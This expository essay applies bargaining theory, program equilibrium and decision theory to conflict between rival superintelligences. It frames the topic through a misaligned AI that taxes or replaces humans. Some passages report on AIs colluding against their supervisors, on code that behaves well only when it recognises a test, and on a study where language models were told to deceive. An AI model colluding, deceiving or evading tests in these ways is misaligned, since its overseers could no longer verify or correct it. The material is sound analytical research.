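### Restraint without a deal

A stronger side may take less now because it expects to take more later. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson develops this idea for humans facing a misaligned superintelligence that wants their zinc. He draws on earlier work on how rulers and bandits decide how much to leave their victims.

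Suppose the AI can either seize everything this year and get 100, then only 10 a year because people have little reason to mine, or tax them and get 30 every year. Let d be its discount factor, the value it puts on income a year from now relative to the same income today. Taxing is then worth 30/(1 − d), and seizing is worth 100 + 10d/(1 − d). Taxing is better when d is above about 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it has no natural lifespan.

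The same calculation applies if people can flee to a rival AI, because seizing everything would drive them away. Even an AI that gets only one chance to take from people may have a reason to trade. If people mine only enough zinc for their own use, the AI has little to steal and may have to pay in advance for more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that humans can't punish, can't escape and can't persuade to wait.

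The model leaves out the important option of replacing the people. If the AI's own machines could produce 40 a year from the same land, seizing the land would be worth 100 + 40d/(1 − d). That is better than taxing for any value of d, and the more patient the AI is, the more it gains by replacing them. Thompson mentions that even an AI that is better at everything may leave mining to humans because its own computing power has better uses. But this counts only the AI's effort, and humans also use land and energy. An AI that could run better workers on that land and energy would have little reason to keep the humans.

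The elder might find it harder to profit from replacing a technologically mature newcomer. If the newcomer's industry is as good as the elder's, and it already gives the elder 30 out of every 40 units it produces, replacing it would gain the elder only the other 10, minus the resources used in the conquest. If the elder wanted paperclips, the newcomer could make them at home instead of shipping tribute between galaxies. But the elder would have to check that the newcomer kept making them, and inspectors from another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive.

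### Why they might fight anyway

Two sides can fail to reach a bargain even when a bargaining range exists. Fearon looked for reasons why rational states might miss a deal that both would prefer to war. He found two explanations convincing, private information and the inability to make binding promises. He thought a third, a prize that the two sides can't divide, was possible but weaker.

Each side may have private information about its own strength, and this can prevent a deal. In the example where the elder wins with probability 0.9, the newcomer should put its own chances at 0.1. If secret weapons lead it to expect more than 0.2, while the elder still expects 0.9, no deal is acceptable to both. Similarly, before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately.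 Fearon attributes much of this disagreement to facts that only Japan knew.

War is possible even when both sides know how likely such secrets are. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the elder makes a final offer. There is an 80 per cent chance that the newcomer is poorly armed and will accept 2. Otherwise it is well armed and will fight unless it is offered at least 10. A war would leave the elder with 80. If the elder offers 10, it avoids war and keeps 90. If it offers 2, it expects 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 80 = 94.4, so it offers 2 and accepts a one in five chance of war.

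The newcomer can't solve this by announcing that it is well armed, because a poorly armed one would say the same. Fearon sees this problem in the events of July 1914, when Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia and a senior German official expected only bluster. A convincing signal is one that a weaker or less determined side would be unwilling to send, such as mobilising an army, but sending it can itself raise the risk of war. But secrets don't always lead to fighting. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

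Bad reasoning should be a less likely cause of disagreement between superintelligences. Fearon cites the economist John Harsanyi's argument that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. But superintelligences may not want to share their information, because revealing where a weapon is can make it useless. Distance makes the problem worse, because news from the far side of the elder's region could take so long to reach the border that the elder's own negotiators might not know how strong the elder is.

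Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should rule Spain, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. The rivals could in principle have taken turns, but nobody would have accepted that. States can also compensate each other with money or land, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out building contracts. Superintelligences would be less attached to custom than nineteenth-century governments, and most of what they want, such as matter and energy, is easy to divide. A newcomer whose makers need all of their only planet could offer territory elsewhere in exchange.

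Bargaining would be hardest with an older superintelligence that wanted no other superintelligence to exist. Even then, a lottery with the same odds of winning as a war would leave both sides better off than fighting, unless the loser refused to shut itself down. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that for this reason disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

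An inability to make binding commitments can also cause preventive war, in which a side attacks because its advantage is shrinking. Suppose the elder would win today with probability 0.9 but will have only an even chance in 100 million years, when the newcomer has caught up technologically. War at either time reduces each side's expected share of the resources by 0.05, and the elder cares equally about the periods before and after that date. If the elder fights today, it expects a share of 0.85 in both periods. If it waits, the newcomer can give it everything for the first 100 million years but will then demand at least 0.45, leaving the elder with at most 0.55. The elder's average is then at most (1 + 0.55)/2 = 0.775, so it attacks. Both sides would have preferred a permanent split that gave the elder 0.90 and the newcomer 0.10, but the newcomer couldn't credibly promise to keep to it.

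The newcomer may have the same fear about the elder. In the border war worked out earlier, the two sides start out almost equal, but the elder becomes stronger as its distant forces arrive. A newcomer that expects the elder to demand more as it gets stronger might prefer to fight early.

A large advantage from striking first can also remove the bargaining range. Suppose the elder wins with probability 0.95 if it strikes first, but only 0.80 if the newcomer does. If war still reduces each side's expected share by 0.05, the elder can expect 0.90 from striking first and the newcomer 0.15. These add up to 1.05, which is more than the whole prize, so no division makes both willing to wait. Lasers that arrive without warning could create this problem for AIs that keep most of their machines in a few places, but scattering the machines would reduce it.

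Territory that is useful in war can cause a similar problem, because each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Almost all territory is like this between superintelligences, since any star can power weapons. An elder that accepts a small share of a galaxy today might use the energy it gains to come back for the rest.

In some wars, neither side makes a serious offer because neither trusts the other to keep a deal. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, points out that from January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, largely because they did not believe that Hitler would honour an agreement. But he notes that long wars that seem to be caused by such distrust often end in negotiated settlements, so distrust can't be the whole explanation. Superintelligences might overcome distrust more easily than states if they could inspect each other's programs and confirm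 what each would do later.

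## Could rival superintelligences bind themselves to a deal without being extorted?

An elder that expects a newcomer to catch up may attack early, because it can't trust the newcomer to keep to today's terms after growing stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell worked out how fast power must shift for this to happen. In his model, each side can secure some share of the future by fighting. War follows when the rising side's share grows in one period by more than the two sides would together save by staying at peace.

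In the preventive war worked out earlier, the elder's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.5, each side loses 0.05 by fighting, and the periods before and after the change count equally. The newcomer can secure 0.05 by fighting now, or 0.45 of the second period by fighting later, which is 0.225 of the whole. It therefore gains 0.175 by waiting, more than the 0.10 that peace saves the two sides together, so the elder attacks. But suppose the newcomer takes so long to catch up that the first period counts for three quarters of the total. Fighting later then secures it only about 0.11, a gain of about 0.06. The elder can now expect up to 0.89 on average from peace, by taking everything at first and 0.55 afterwards, compared with 0.85 from war. A newcomer whose technology improves explosively in its first years is therefore in much more danger of attack than one that grows slowly.

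Powell is more reassuring about territory. He describes Fearon's earlier result that two sides can trade land piece by piece without fighting, even though each piece strengthens the side that gains it. This works as long as a small concession only slightly shifts the odds of winning a war. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, bargaining is sure to break down only when one concession shifts those odds by about 11 percentage points or more. Losing a vital mountain pass might shift them that much, but losing a single star rarely would.

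A side may also attack because guarding a peace forever would take too many resources. Suppose a deal gives the elder 0.90, but it must use 0.08 to watch the newcomer. That leaves it 0.82, so it would do better to fight a war worth 0.85 that ended the need for guards. In all these cases, the two sides could avoid war if each could show the other what it would do later.

### Programs that read each other's code

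Game theorists study this possibility with games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses what to do. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs where no player could do better by changing only its own.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the start, two AIs get 3 each if both spare and 1 each if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. One program an AI could submit, now known as CliqueBot, spares any program whose code is identical to its own and attacks everything else. If both AIs submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot attacks it and it gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

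Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses as its benchmark. Programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach, as long as each player gets at least what the others couldn't stop it from getting. For two superintelligences, that includes every split in the bargaining range, even the most lopsided, so visible code can make a deal hold but doesn't determine which deal they make.

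CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that two CliqueBots would attack each other if their programs were encoded differently. CliqueBot would therefore be useless between species, because no alien program is going to match one from Earth character for character.

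### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot, which spares its opponent only if it can prove, from the opponent's code, that the opponent will spare it. Nobody can exploit FairBot if its logic is sound, because it never spares an attacker. Two FairBots spare each other, which is surprising because each needs a proof about the other before it will spare.

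The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove, about some particular statement, that if the statement has a proof then it is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. For two FairBots, the argument goes like this:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots spare each other".
2. If this statement had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof, learn that the other was going to spare it, and spare the other. The statement would then be true.
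3. Step 2 uses nothing except the FairBots' code, so the formal system can carry it out. The system therefore proves that if the statement has a proof, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves the statement. Both FairBots find the proof and spare each other.

The two FairBots can use different programming languages, and even somewhat different axioms, which is promising for agents from different planets. A real program can't search for proofs forever, but Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs with a limit on proof length.

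Small changes to the program can reverse the result. Suppose a program spares its opponent *unless* it can prove that the opponent will attack. Two of these programs attack each other, even though they sound more trusting than FairBot, because the same argument now yields a proof that they will attack. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when this trusting program meets a FairBot with the same search limit. Swapping "spare" and "attack" throughout turns each program into the other, and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two searches must therefore succeed or fail together, so exactly one of the programs attacks. It has to be FairBot, since FairBot never spares an attacker, so the trusting program gets 0.

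FairBot also spares programs that spare everybody, including Soares's rock with "cooperate" written on it. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such programs. Before sparing an opponent, PrudentBot requires a second proof that the opponent would attack a program that always attacks. It therefore spares itself and FairBot but attacks anything that spares unconditionally. A friendly AI that spared every stranger out of kindness would lose everything to an older superintelligence that worked this way, and would do better as a FairBot.

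The second proof can be hard to find because PrudentBot may have to show that its opponent's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues explain that such a proof might exceed the search limit, and whether it does is an open problem in logic.

### Cooperation by simulation

Cooper and colleagues argue that if the opponent is something like a large neural network, it may be impossible in practice to prove anything useful about what it will do. You could instead run its code to see what it does, but if two programs each begin by simulating the other, neither will finish.

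*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple solution, a program that cooperates outright with some small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the simulated opponent does.

Suppose an Earth AI and an elder both submit this program with the probability set at 10 per cent. Whenever a copy runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and spares the other side outright if the number is below 0.10. One run might go as follows.

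1. The Earth AI draws 0.62, so it simulates the elder.
2. The simulated elder draws 0.35, so it simulates the Earth AI.
3. This inner Earth AI draws 0.04, so it spares the elder without simulating anybody.
4. The simulated elder copies it and spares.
5. The real Earth AI copies the simulated elder and spares the real one.

The real elder does its own run, which may go deeper, but the elder also spares its opponent because the innermost program always spares. On average, each side runs ten programs, counting the real one. An opponent that always attacks gets 5 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time, averaging 1.4. It would get 3 by submitting the same program as everyone else.

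Lowering the probability to 1 per cent would give attackers even less, but each side would then run a hundred programs on average. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions long run times as a weakness of this method. Long run times would be a bigger weakness for a newcomer, which might not have a computer large enough to run an elder even once.

The two sides don't have to choose the same method. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that his program and a proof-based FairBot also form a cooperative equilibrium with each other.

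Simulation is harder to use with three or more players. If each program simulates two others 90 per cent of the time, it starts 1.8 new simulations on average, and the simulations can multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many more layers each copy simulates. The programs can then sustain any outcome that gives every player strictly more than its guaranteed minimum. Cooper and colleagues also proved that, without the shared sequence, simulation alone can't sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's result.

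### Tests with visible code

Until recently, nearly all of this was theory about programs that people wrote by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs. For the reading test, they collected 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each strategy would spare a harmless partner in all ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies had meaningless titles, and 84 per cent when the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that used randomness.

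In the writing test, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each copy wrote ten versions of its program in each of ten runs, and could read the opponent's previous version before writing each new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers didn't score much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated evolution from these scores, honest and deceptive populations were both stable in the repeated dilemma. In a grid game about collecting coins, the copies told only to maximise their score took over.

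This is only weak evidence that superintelligences could use program equilibrium. The programs read each other's code much less after the first version, when they relied more on the opponent's past behavior. Much of the cooperation in the repeated dilemma was probably ordinary tit for tat, which works because the players meet again, and an AI that loses a war may not get a second round.

Duclaux and colleagues asked how much of an opponent's code a program needs to see. They took eight simple programs and gave each a blurred signal about which of the eight it was facing. A program would spare its opponent only if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it wanted to spare. When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the signals compared how programs behaved, a signal that removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty produced no cooperation. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became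 an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence could cooperate once the signal removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty, while those that required certainty needed a signal that removed all of it.

The exact thresholds depend on those eight programs and on an assumption about the open problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, though without a single sharp threshold. Duclaux and colleagues regard these results as a warning, because they worry that AIs will cooperate with each other against the humans who supervise them.

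### Would this work between stars?

A weaker mind may be able to verify a stronger one's code if the stronger one supplies a proof of how the code behaves. Checking each step of a proof can be mechanical even when finding the proof takes genius. Duclaux and colleagues relied on this. AI models wrote most of their 159,000 lines of formal mathematics, and a proof checker confirmed every theorem, so nobody had to trust the models. A newcomer could likewise require an elder to prove that its code will keep the deal.

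The elder would need code simple enough to allow proofs about its behavior, and the newcomer would have to state precisely what it wanted proved. A proof that the elder will never fire on the newcomer's planets does not rule out dimming their suns. A cleverer elder is more likely to find something harmful that the newcomer forgot to rule out.

A worse problem is that the elder might not be running the code it shows. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises its choice of program are those of the ordinary game without visible code. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both attack. An elder that opens one fleet to inspection and hides another can make this kind of swap. Tests of behaviour have the same flaw, since a program can behave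 well whenever it recognises a test.

Imperfect verification can be enough to deter cheating. If a side gets 3 for honesty, 5 for cheating unnoticed, and 1 if the other side notices in time, cheating does better on average than honesty only when the chance of detection is below 50 per cent. If successful cheating were worth 100 instead of 5, deterring it would take about a 98 per cent chance of detection. Low-stakes, local deals are therefore much easier to enforce than a promise never to take a galaxy.

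Delay makes all of this harder. In the border case worked out earlier, the two sides meet 250 million light years from Earth and 750 million from the elder's home. Any code sent from the elder's home is at least 750 million years old when it reaches the border, so it is useful only if the elder can't have changed it since. Fleets at the border could inspect each other and make a treaty within a few years, but the treaty wouldn't bind reinforcements that set out long before it existed. An AI whose scattered copies all keep the same fixed policy could solve this problem, because its border fleet would already know what the other copies will do.

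An AI that shows its code to a rival may also reveal what weapons it has. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies players with secrets who use programs that can make both their actions and their disclosures depend on the other player's program. An AI could then reveal its strength only to a rival that would do the same, which would remove some of the secrets that lead to war.

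### Building a successor together

Two AIs that can't verify each other could build a third AI together. Both would watch every step of its construction, so both would know its code. Then they would give it their resources and shut down. Nobody would need to check the elder's old code, because that code would no longer control anything.

The elder could still hold something back, or hide a flaw in the successor that the newcomer would be too slow to notice. Handing over resources in stages would limit what either side could gain by cheating at any one stage. A small hidden force would face the combined strength of both sides, but it might still be dangerous if it could copy itself unnoticed.

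In a values handshake, the successor maximises a weighted sum of the two AIs' original utilities, but the weights don't determine each AI's share of territory. Suppose both AIs value territory in proportion to its size, and the successor gives the elder's utility a weight of 0.9 and the newcomer's 0.1. Each star then adds nine times as much to the total when used for the elder's goals, so the successor uses every star for those goals.

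With diminishing returns, the newcomer keeps some territory. If each side's utility is the square root of its share, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the newcomer about 1.2 per cent, and it would need weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to get 10 per cent. Even the simple average in Alexander's story is meaningless until the AIs agree on units, because doubling every number in one side's utility doubles that side's weight in the average. The AIs would do better to agree on an outcome first, for example with the Nash bargaining solution, and then look for weights that produce it. When both sides value territory in proportion to its size, no weights will single out a 90 to 10 split, so the AIs would have to write the split itself into the successor's goals.

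The usual justification for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose the original AIs and their successor all maximise expected utility, and the successor is indifferent between two options whenever both originals are. Then the successor's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. If the successor also prefers whatever both originals prefer, neither weight can be negative. Harsanyi meant this as an argument about ethics, with citizens in place of AIs.

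The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be or whether merging is a good idea. It also leaves no room for valuing a fair procedure. If the two AIs both want the same indivisible planet and the weighted sums are equal whichever one gets it, the successor is indifferent between tossing a coin for the planet and giving it to the elder, though the difference would probably matter to the newcomer.

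Harsanyi's result also assumes that both sides assign the same probabilities to events. Suppose the elder is 90 per cent sure that a certain region contains another civilisation, and the newcomer is 90 per cent sure that it doesn't. Each would rather bet a galaxy on the question than split the galaxy evenly, because each thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning the whole thing. A successor with fixed weights and a single set of probabilities has no reason to make that bet. Critch showed in 2017 that a merged agent that served both sides as well as possible, as each side judges it, would gradually give more weight to whichever side had predicted better. A newcomer should be wary of agreeing to this with an elder that has seen far more of the universe and would therefore probably predict better.

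### The race to commit

An AI that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. The game of chicken illustrates this. Suppose two AIs reach an empty cluster of galaxies at the same time, and each can either claim all of it or offer to share. If both share, they get 5 each. If one claims and the other shares, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets 1. If both claim, they fight and get nothing.

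An AI that sees its rival irrevocably committed to claiming should give way, because yielding gets it 1 and fighting gets it 0. The first AI to make a visible commitment therefore gets 9. But if both commit before seeing the other's commitment, they fight. Even without commitments, in the only equilibrium where both AIs use the same strategy, each claims with probability 0.8. They then fight 64 per cent of the time and get 1.8 each on average.

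In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that agents in such situations want to commit as early as possible, and that this could end in disaster. An AI that thinks about its rival first may work out that the rival has already committed, and so have a reason to give way. Committing without thinking about the rival avoids this pressure. The advantage therefore goes to whichever AI commits while knowing least, and an AI might bind itself for billions of years to a policy it chose in its first few seconds. The race can start before the AIs have any contact, if each can predict the other.

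Distance makes conflicting commitments more likely, because two AIs in different galaxies can both commit millions of years before either learns what the other has done. A superintelligence might understand this danger and wait, but Kokotajlo is partly concerned with an earlier period, when an AI can already bind itself but isn't yet wise enough to know what it is doing.

An updateless agent could do better by adopting a policy of never rewarding a rival for committing first. A rival that foresaw this policy would gain nothing by rushing to commit, and might as well share. The policy fails against a rival that has already committed without first predicting the agent's policy, and the two then fight.

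### Refusing to reward threats

The same policy can protect an AI against extortion. Suppose an elder demands something it values at 20 units of resources, and would use up 2 units inflicting the damage it threatens. If the newcomer gives in with probability g, the elder's expected gain from threatening, and following through if refused, is 20g − 2(1 − g). This is positive whenever g is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A newcomer that refuses nine times out of ten is still worth threatening, so it has to refuse almost every time, and the elder has to know that it will.

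Refusing to give in to threats is harder for a friendly AI than for a paperclip maximiser. The elder would threaten whatever the newcomer cares about most, and a friendly AI cares about people. An elder that could create conscious minds might threaten to make them suffer. If the AI refused and the elder carried out the threat anyway, those minds would suffer because of a policy that was meant to protect them.

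Threats are also hard to define. A common test is whether the elder would still do the harmful thing if it were certain that the newcomer would refuse. Suppose the elder now holds 0.80 and expects 0.85 from war. It would attack anyway, so "pay me or I attack" is only a warning, and the newcomer might reasonably pay. If attacking would leave the elder worse off, the same words are a threat.

By this test, though, a doomed newcomer that offers not to destroy 2 per cent of the prize in return for 1 per cent is also making a threat, since the destruction would gain it nothing. An elder that never rewarded threats would refuse the deal, and the newcomer would lose its main source of leverage. The newcomer could reply that the elder is the aggressor because it came to conquer. That is true if the baseline is a world in which the two never met, but if the baseline is a world in which the newcomer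 surrenders quietly, the newcomer is the aggressor.

An elder could also cheat the test by changing its own goals. If it made itself want to burn galaxies, it would burn them whether or not the newcomer paid, and its demand would look like a warning. The newcomer would have to find out why the elder had acquired this desire, which may be impossible from a distance. Nobody has a definition of a threat that handles all of these cases.

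### When ideas of fairness differ

A newcomer that refuses every offer it considers unfair will sometimes end up at war with an elder that sincerely thought its offer was fair. In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed a softer rule, in which an agent sometimes accepts an offer it considers unfair. The agent sets the probability of accepting so that the proposer expects slightly less than it would have got from the split the agent considers fair.

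Suppose peace would save 10 units. The newcomer thinks 5 each is fair, but the elder proposes to keep 7 and give the newcomer 3. The newcomer accepts with probability 0.7. The elder then expects 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, just under the 5 it would get from an equal split, and the newcomer expects 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. If the elder tries to keep 9, the newcomer accepts with probability 0.54, and the elder expects 4.86. The elder can never gain by asking for more than 5.

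This is better than always refusing, which would give both sides nothing, and better than always accepting, which would encourage the elder to keep 9.9. Refusal is also less likely when the disagreement is small. If the elder proposed to keep 6, the newcomer could accept 82 per cent of the time. But the main example still carries a 30 per cent chance of war over 2 units. The rule also assumes that the elder can predict how the newcomer will respond, which requires visible code or something close to it.

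### Making conflict less harmful

If two AIs can't rule out a clash, they may be able to make it less destructive. In 2021, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement for cases where players hand their decisions to delegates. It changes the delegates' instructions so that every player does at least as well as in the original game, however the delegates would have played it.

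In the game of chicken above, the two AIs could tell their border fleets to replace any real war with a simulated one, which would give each AI 1 instead of 0. The fleets must keep bargaining as if the simulated war were as bad as a real one. Otherwise they would have nothing to lose by claiming, and would claim every time. If they do bargain as before, they still clash 64 per cent of the time, but each AI's expected payoff rises from 1.8 to 1.8 + 0.64 = 2.44. The AIs don't need to know how often the fleets will clash, since the change helps at any frequency above zero.

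Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. A friendly AI might give itself an extra goal of preventing something harmless, such as the making of a useless kind of crystal, and respond to threats to make crystals exactly as it would have responded to threats against people. An extortionist could then threaten to make crystals, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. This works only if the extortionist expects to gain at least as much from the new threat as from the old one, and if the AI doesn't become a more tempting target.

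In 2024, Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied what AIs could achieve with programs that renegotiate. If two such programs are about to clash, each looks for outcomes that are better for both and switches to one they both accept. The researchers showed that, under fairly mild assumptions about what players believe, each player prefers to use such a program. The risky assumption is, roughly, that a rival won't demand more if it knows that renegotiation could avert a clash.

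They also found that renegotiation guarantees each player only its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the game of chicken this is 1, which is what an AI gets when it shares and its rival claims. An AI that insisted on more than 1 after every clash would do better by claiming than by giving way, and its rival could do the same. When an elder and a newcomer are dividing a single prize, one efficient outcome gives the elder everything, so the newcomer's guaranteed minimum may be nothing.

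## Is acausal trade a coherent idea?

Two AIs must make contact before they can read each other's code or build a successor together. In Alexander's story, 9-tsiak reaches its agreement without contacting anybody, and its partner may not exist. This can work only if predicting another agent can replace everything that normally makes agents keep a deal.

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents that cannot affect each other, each acting on a prediction of the other. Suppose an Earth AI wants forests and an AI in an unreachable galaxy wants crystals. Each has one spare star, but the Earth AI's star is better for making crystals and the other AI's star is better for growing forests. Each AI gets 1 unit of value from using its own star for its own goal, and 3 if the other AI uses its star for that goal. They therefore get 1 each if both use their stars for their own goals, and 3 each if both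 use them for the other's. If only one AI uses its star for the other's goal, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. This makes the exchange a prisoner's dilemma. The trade also requires each AI to care about things it will never see, since an AI that valued only the forests it could visit would have nothing to gain.

In ordinary trade, a buyer who receives nothing can refuse to pay or warn other people about the seller. In acausal trade, neither AI ever learns whether the other delivered. Each can rely only on its prediction of the other, which must be good enough to account for a last-minute change of mind.

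Simulating a partner is one way to predict it, but it isn't the same as trading with it. A promise from 9-tsiak's model of an elder is worthless unless real elders reason as the model did. Trade also doesn't require simulation, since two agents can instead use proofs about each other. Andrew Critch argues in *acausal normalcy* that such proofs take far less computation.

Two agents can also help each other by coincidence, which is not trade. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference with pocket calculators. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe both add 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336, so you can learn what one shows by looking at the other. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by chance, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. Likewise, the Earth AI has not traded if the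 distant AI would grow forests whatever the Earth AI did.

### What the decision theories recommend

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a prediction can give you a reason to act when you can't affect the predictor. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

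Under causal decision theory, you judge an option by what it would cause. Your choice can't change what is already in the box, so you take both and get $1,000 more than if you had taken one. Under evidential decision theory, you judge an option by what you would expect on learning that you had chosen it. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential agent takes one box even if the predictor is right only 51 per cent of the time.

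David Lewis showed in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma against your psychological twin has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Suppose the two AIs with spare stars are near-copies that make the same choice with probability r. An evidential agent expects 3r from giving and r + 4(1 − r) from keeping, so it gives when r is above two thirds. A causal agent keeps its star whatever r is, because keeping gains it 1 whether or not the other AI gives.

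Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, under which you treat your choice as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If a near-copy computes the same function, its output changes with yours, so you give. If a predictor has an accurate model of that function, her prediction changes too, so you take one box.

Functional reasoning differs from evidential reasoning when a correlation doesn't come from anyone's reasoning. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them lung cancer. Only 1 per cent of everyone else gets it. A simple evidential agent refuses to smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on their decision. Similarly, if two AIs tended to act alike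 only because both had the same kind of faulty memory chip, an evidential agent might see a reason to give, but a functional agent would not.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation. It makes the same choices as a functional agent in Newcomb's problem and in the exchange with a near-copy.

### The causal objection

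Causal decision theorists think that all this talk of prediction misses something simple. Their argument goes like this:

1. When you choose, the million is already in the box or it isn't. Likewise, the distant AI will give or it won't, and nothing you do can reach it.
2. If the box is full, taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing.
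3. If one option is better in every situation you might be in, and you can't affect which one you are in, you should take that option even when you don't know which it is.
4. So you should take both boxes, and an AI should keep its star.

On this view, someone who leaves the $1,000 behind gives up money for good news about a box whose contents they can't change. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that people who take one box must, to be consistent, also refuse to smoke in the lesion case.

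The usual reply is that people who take one box end up rich. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, answered in 1999 that the predictor rewards irrationality. Someone who takes one box and finds a million dollars in it could have had $1,001,000 by taking both, while someone who takes both and leaves with $1,000 could not have gotten the million by choosing differently.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) makes the objection more concrete. He imagines a town that Norwegians and Italians settled, where a predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. She might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal thinks that if you knew exactly how your background was connected to her prediction, you would see that you should take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible connection, you should also take both when you don't know which connection is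 real.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects the last step. Your choice is evidence about what is in the box only until you know the connection, so he sees the situations before and after as different problems, which can have different answers.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to Joyce that the predictor rewards people she expects to take one box, whatever their way of thinking, and that anybody can be such a person. They also argue that you can consistently take one box and keep smoking, because the predictor models your reasoning and the lesion does not. But a predictor who relies on bowling scores doesn't model your reasoning either, so a functional agent should probably take both boxes in Neal's town. His example is therefore a problem for evidential decision theory, but not for trade between AIs that understand each other's reasoning.

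Functional decision theory has its own difficulty, because it requires an agent to imagine its decision function giving a different output. A function's output is logically necessary, so this is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 makes 7000. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If the theory had recommended taking both boxes, it would follow that the opaque box was empty, but also that it held a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed the theory, accept that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning.

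*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) may offer a way around this. It describes an agent that is uncertain about both the world and its own policy. The agent treats its actions as evidence about other agents that work in similar ways, so it never has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false. This keeps much of the appeal of functional decision theory, but the agent is still open to the causal objection because it is a kind of evidential agent.

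### When a causal agent would trade

A causal agent may take one box if it thinks it could be a simulation. Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating your thoughts in detail, so you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000. If the two are equally likely, taking one box is better on average by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

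This assumes that the simulated person wants the real one to get the money. The assumption is easier to accept for an AI that wants forests, because the simulated AI also wants real forests. If the distant AI simulates the Earth AI to decide whether to give, and the Earth AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it is that simulation, then giving is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 more to it than keeping, so a causal agent would give.

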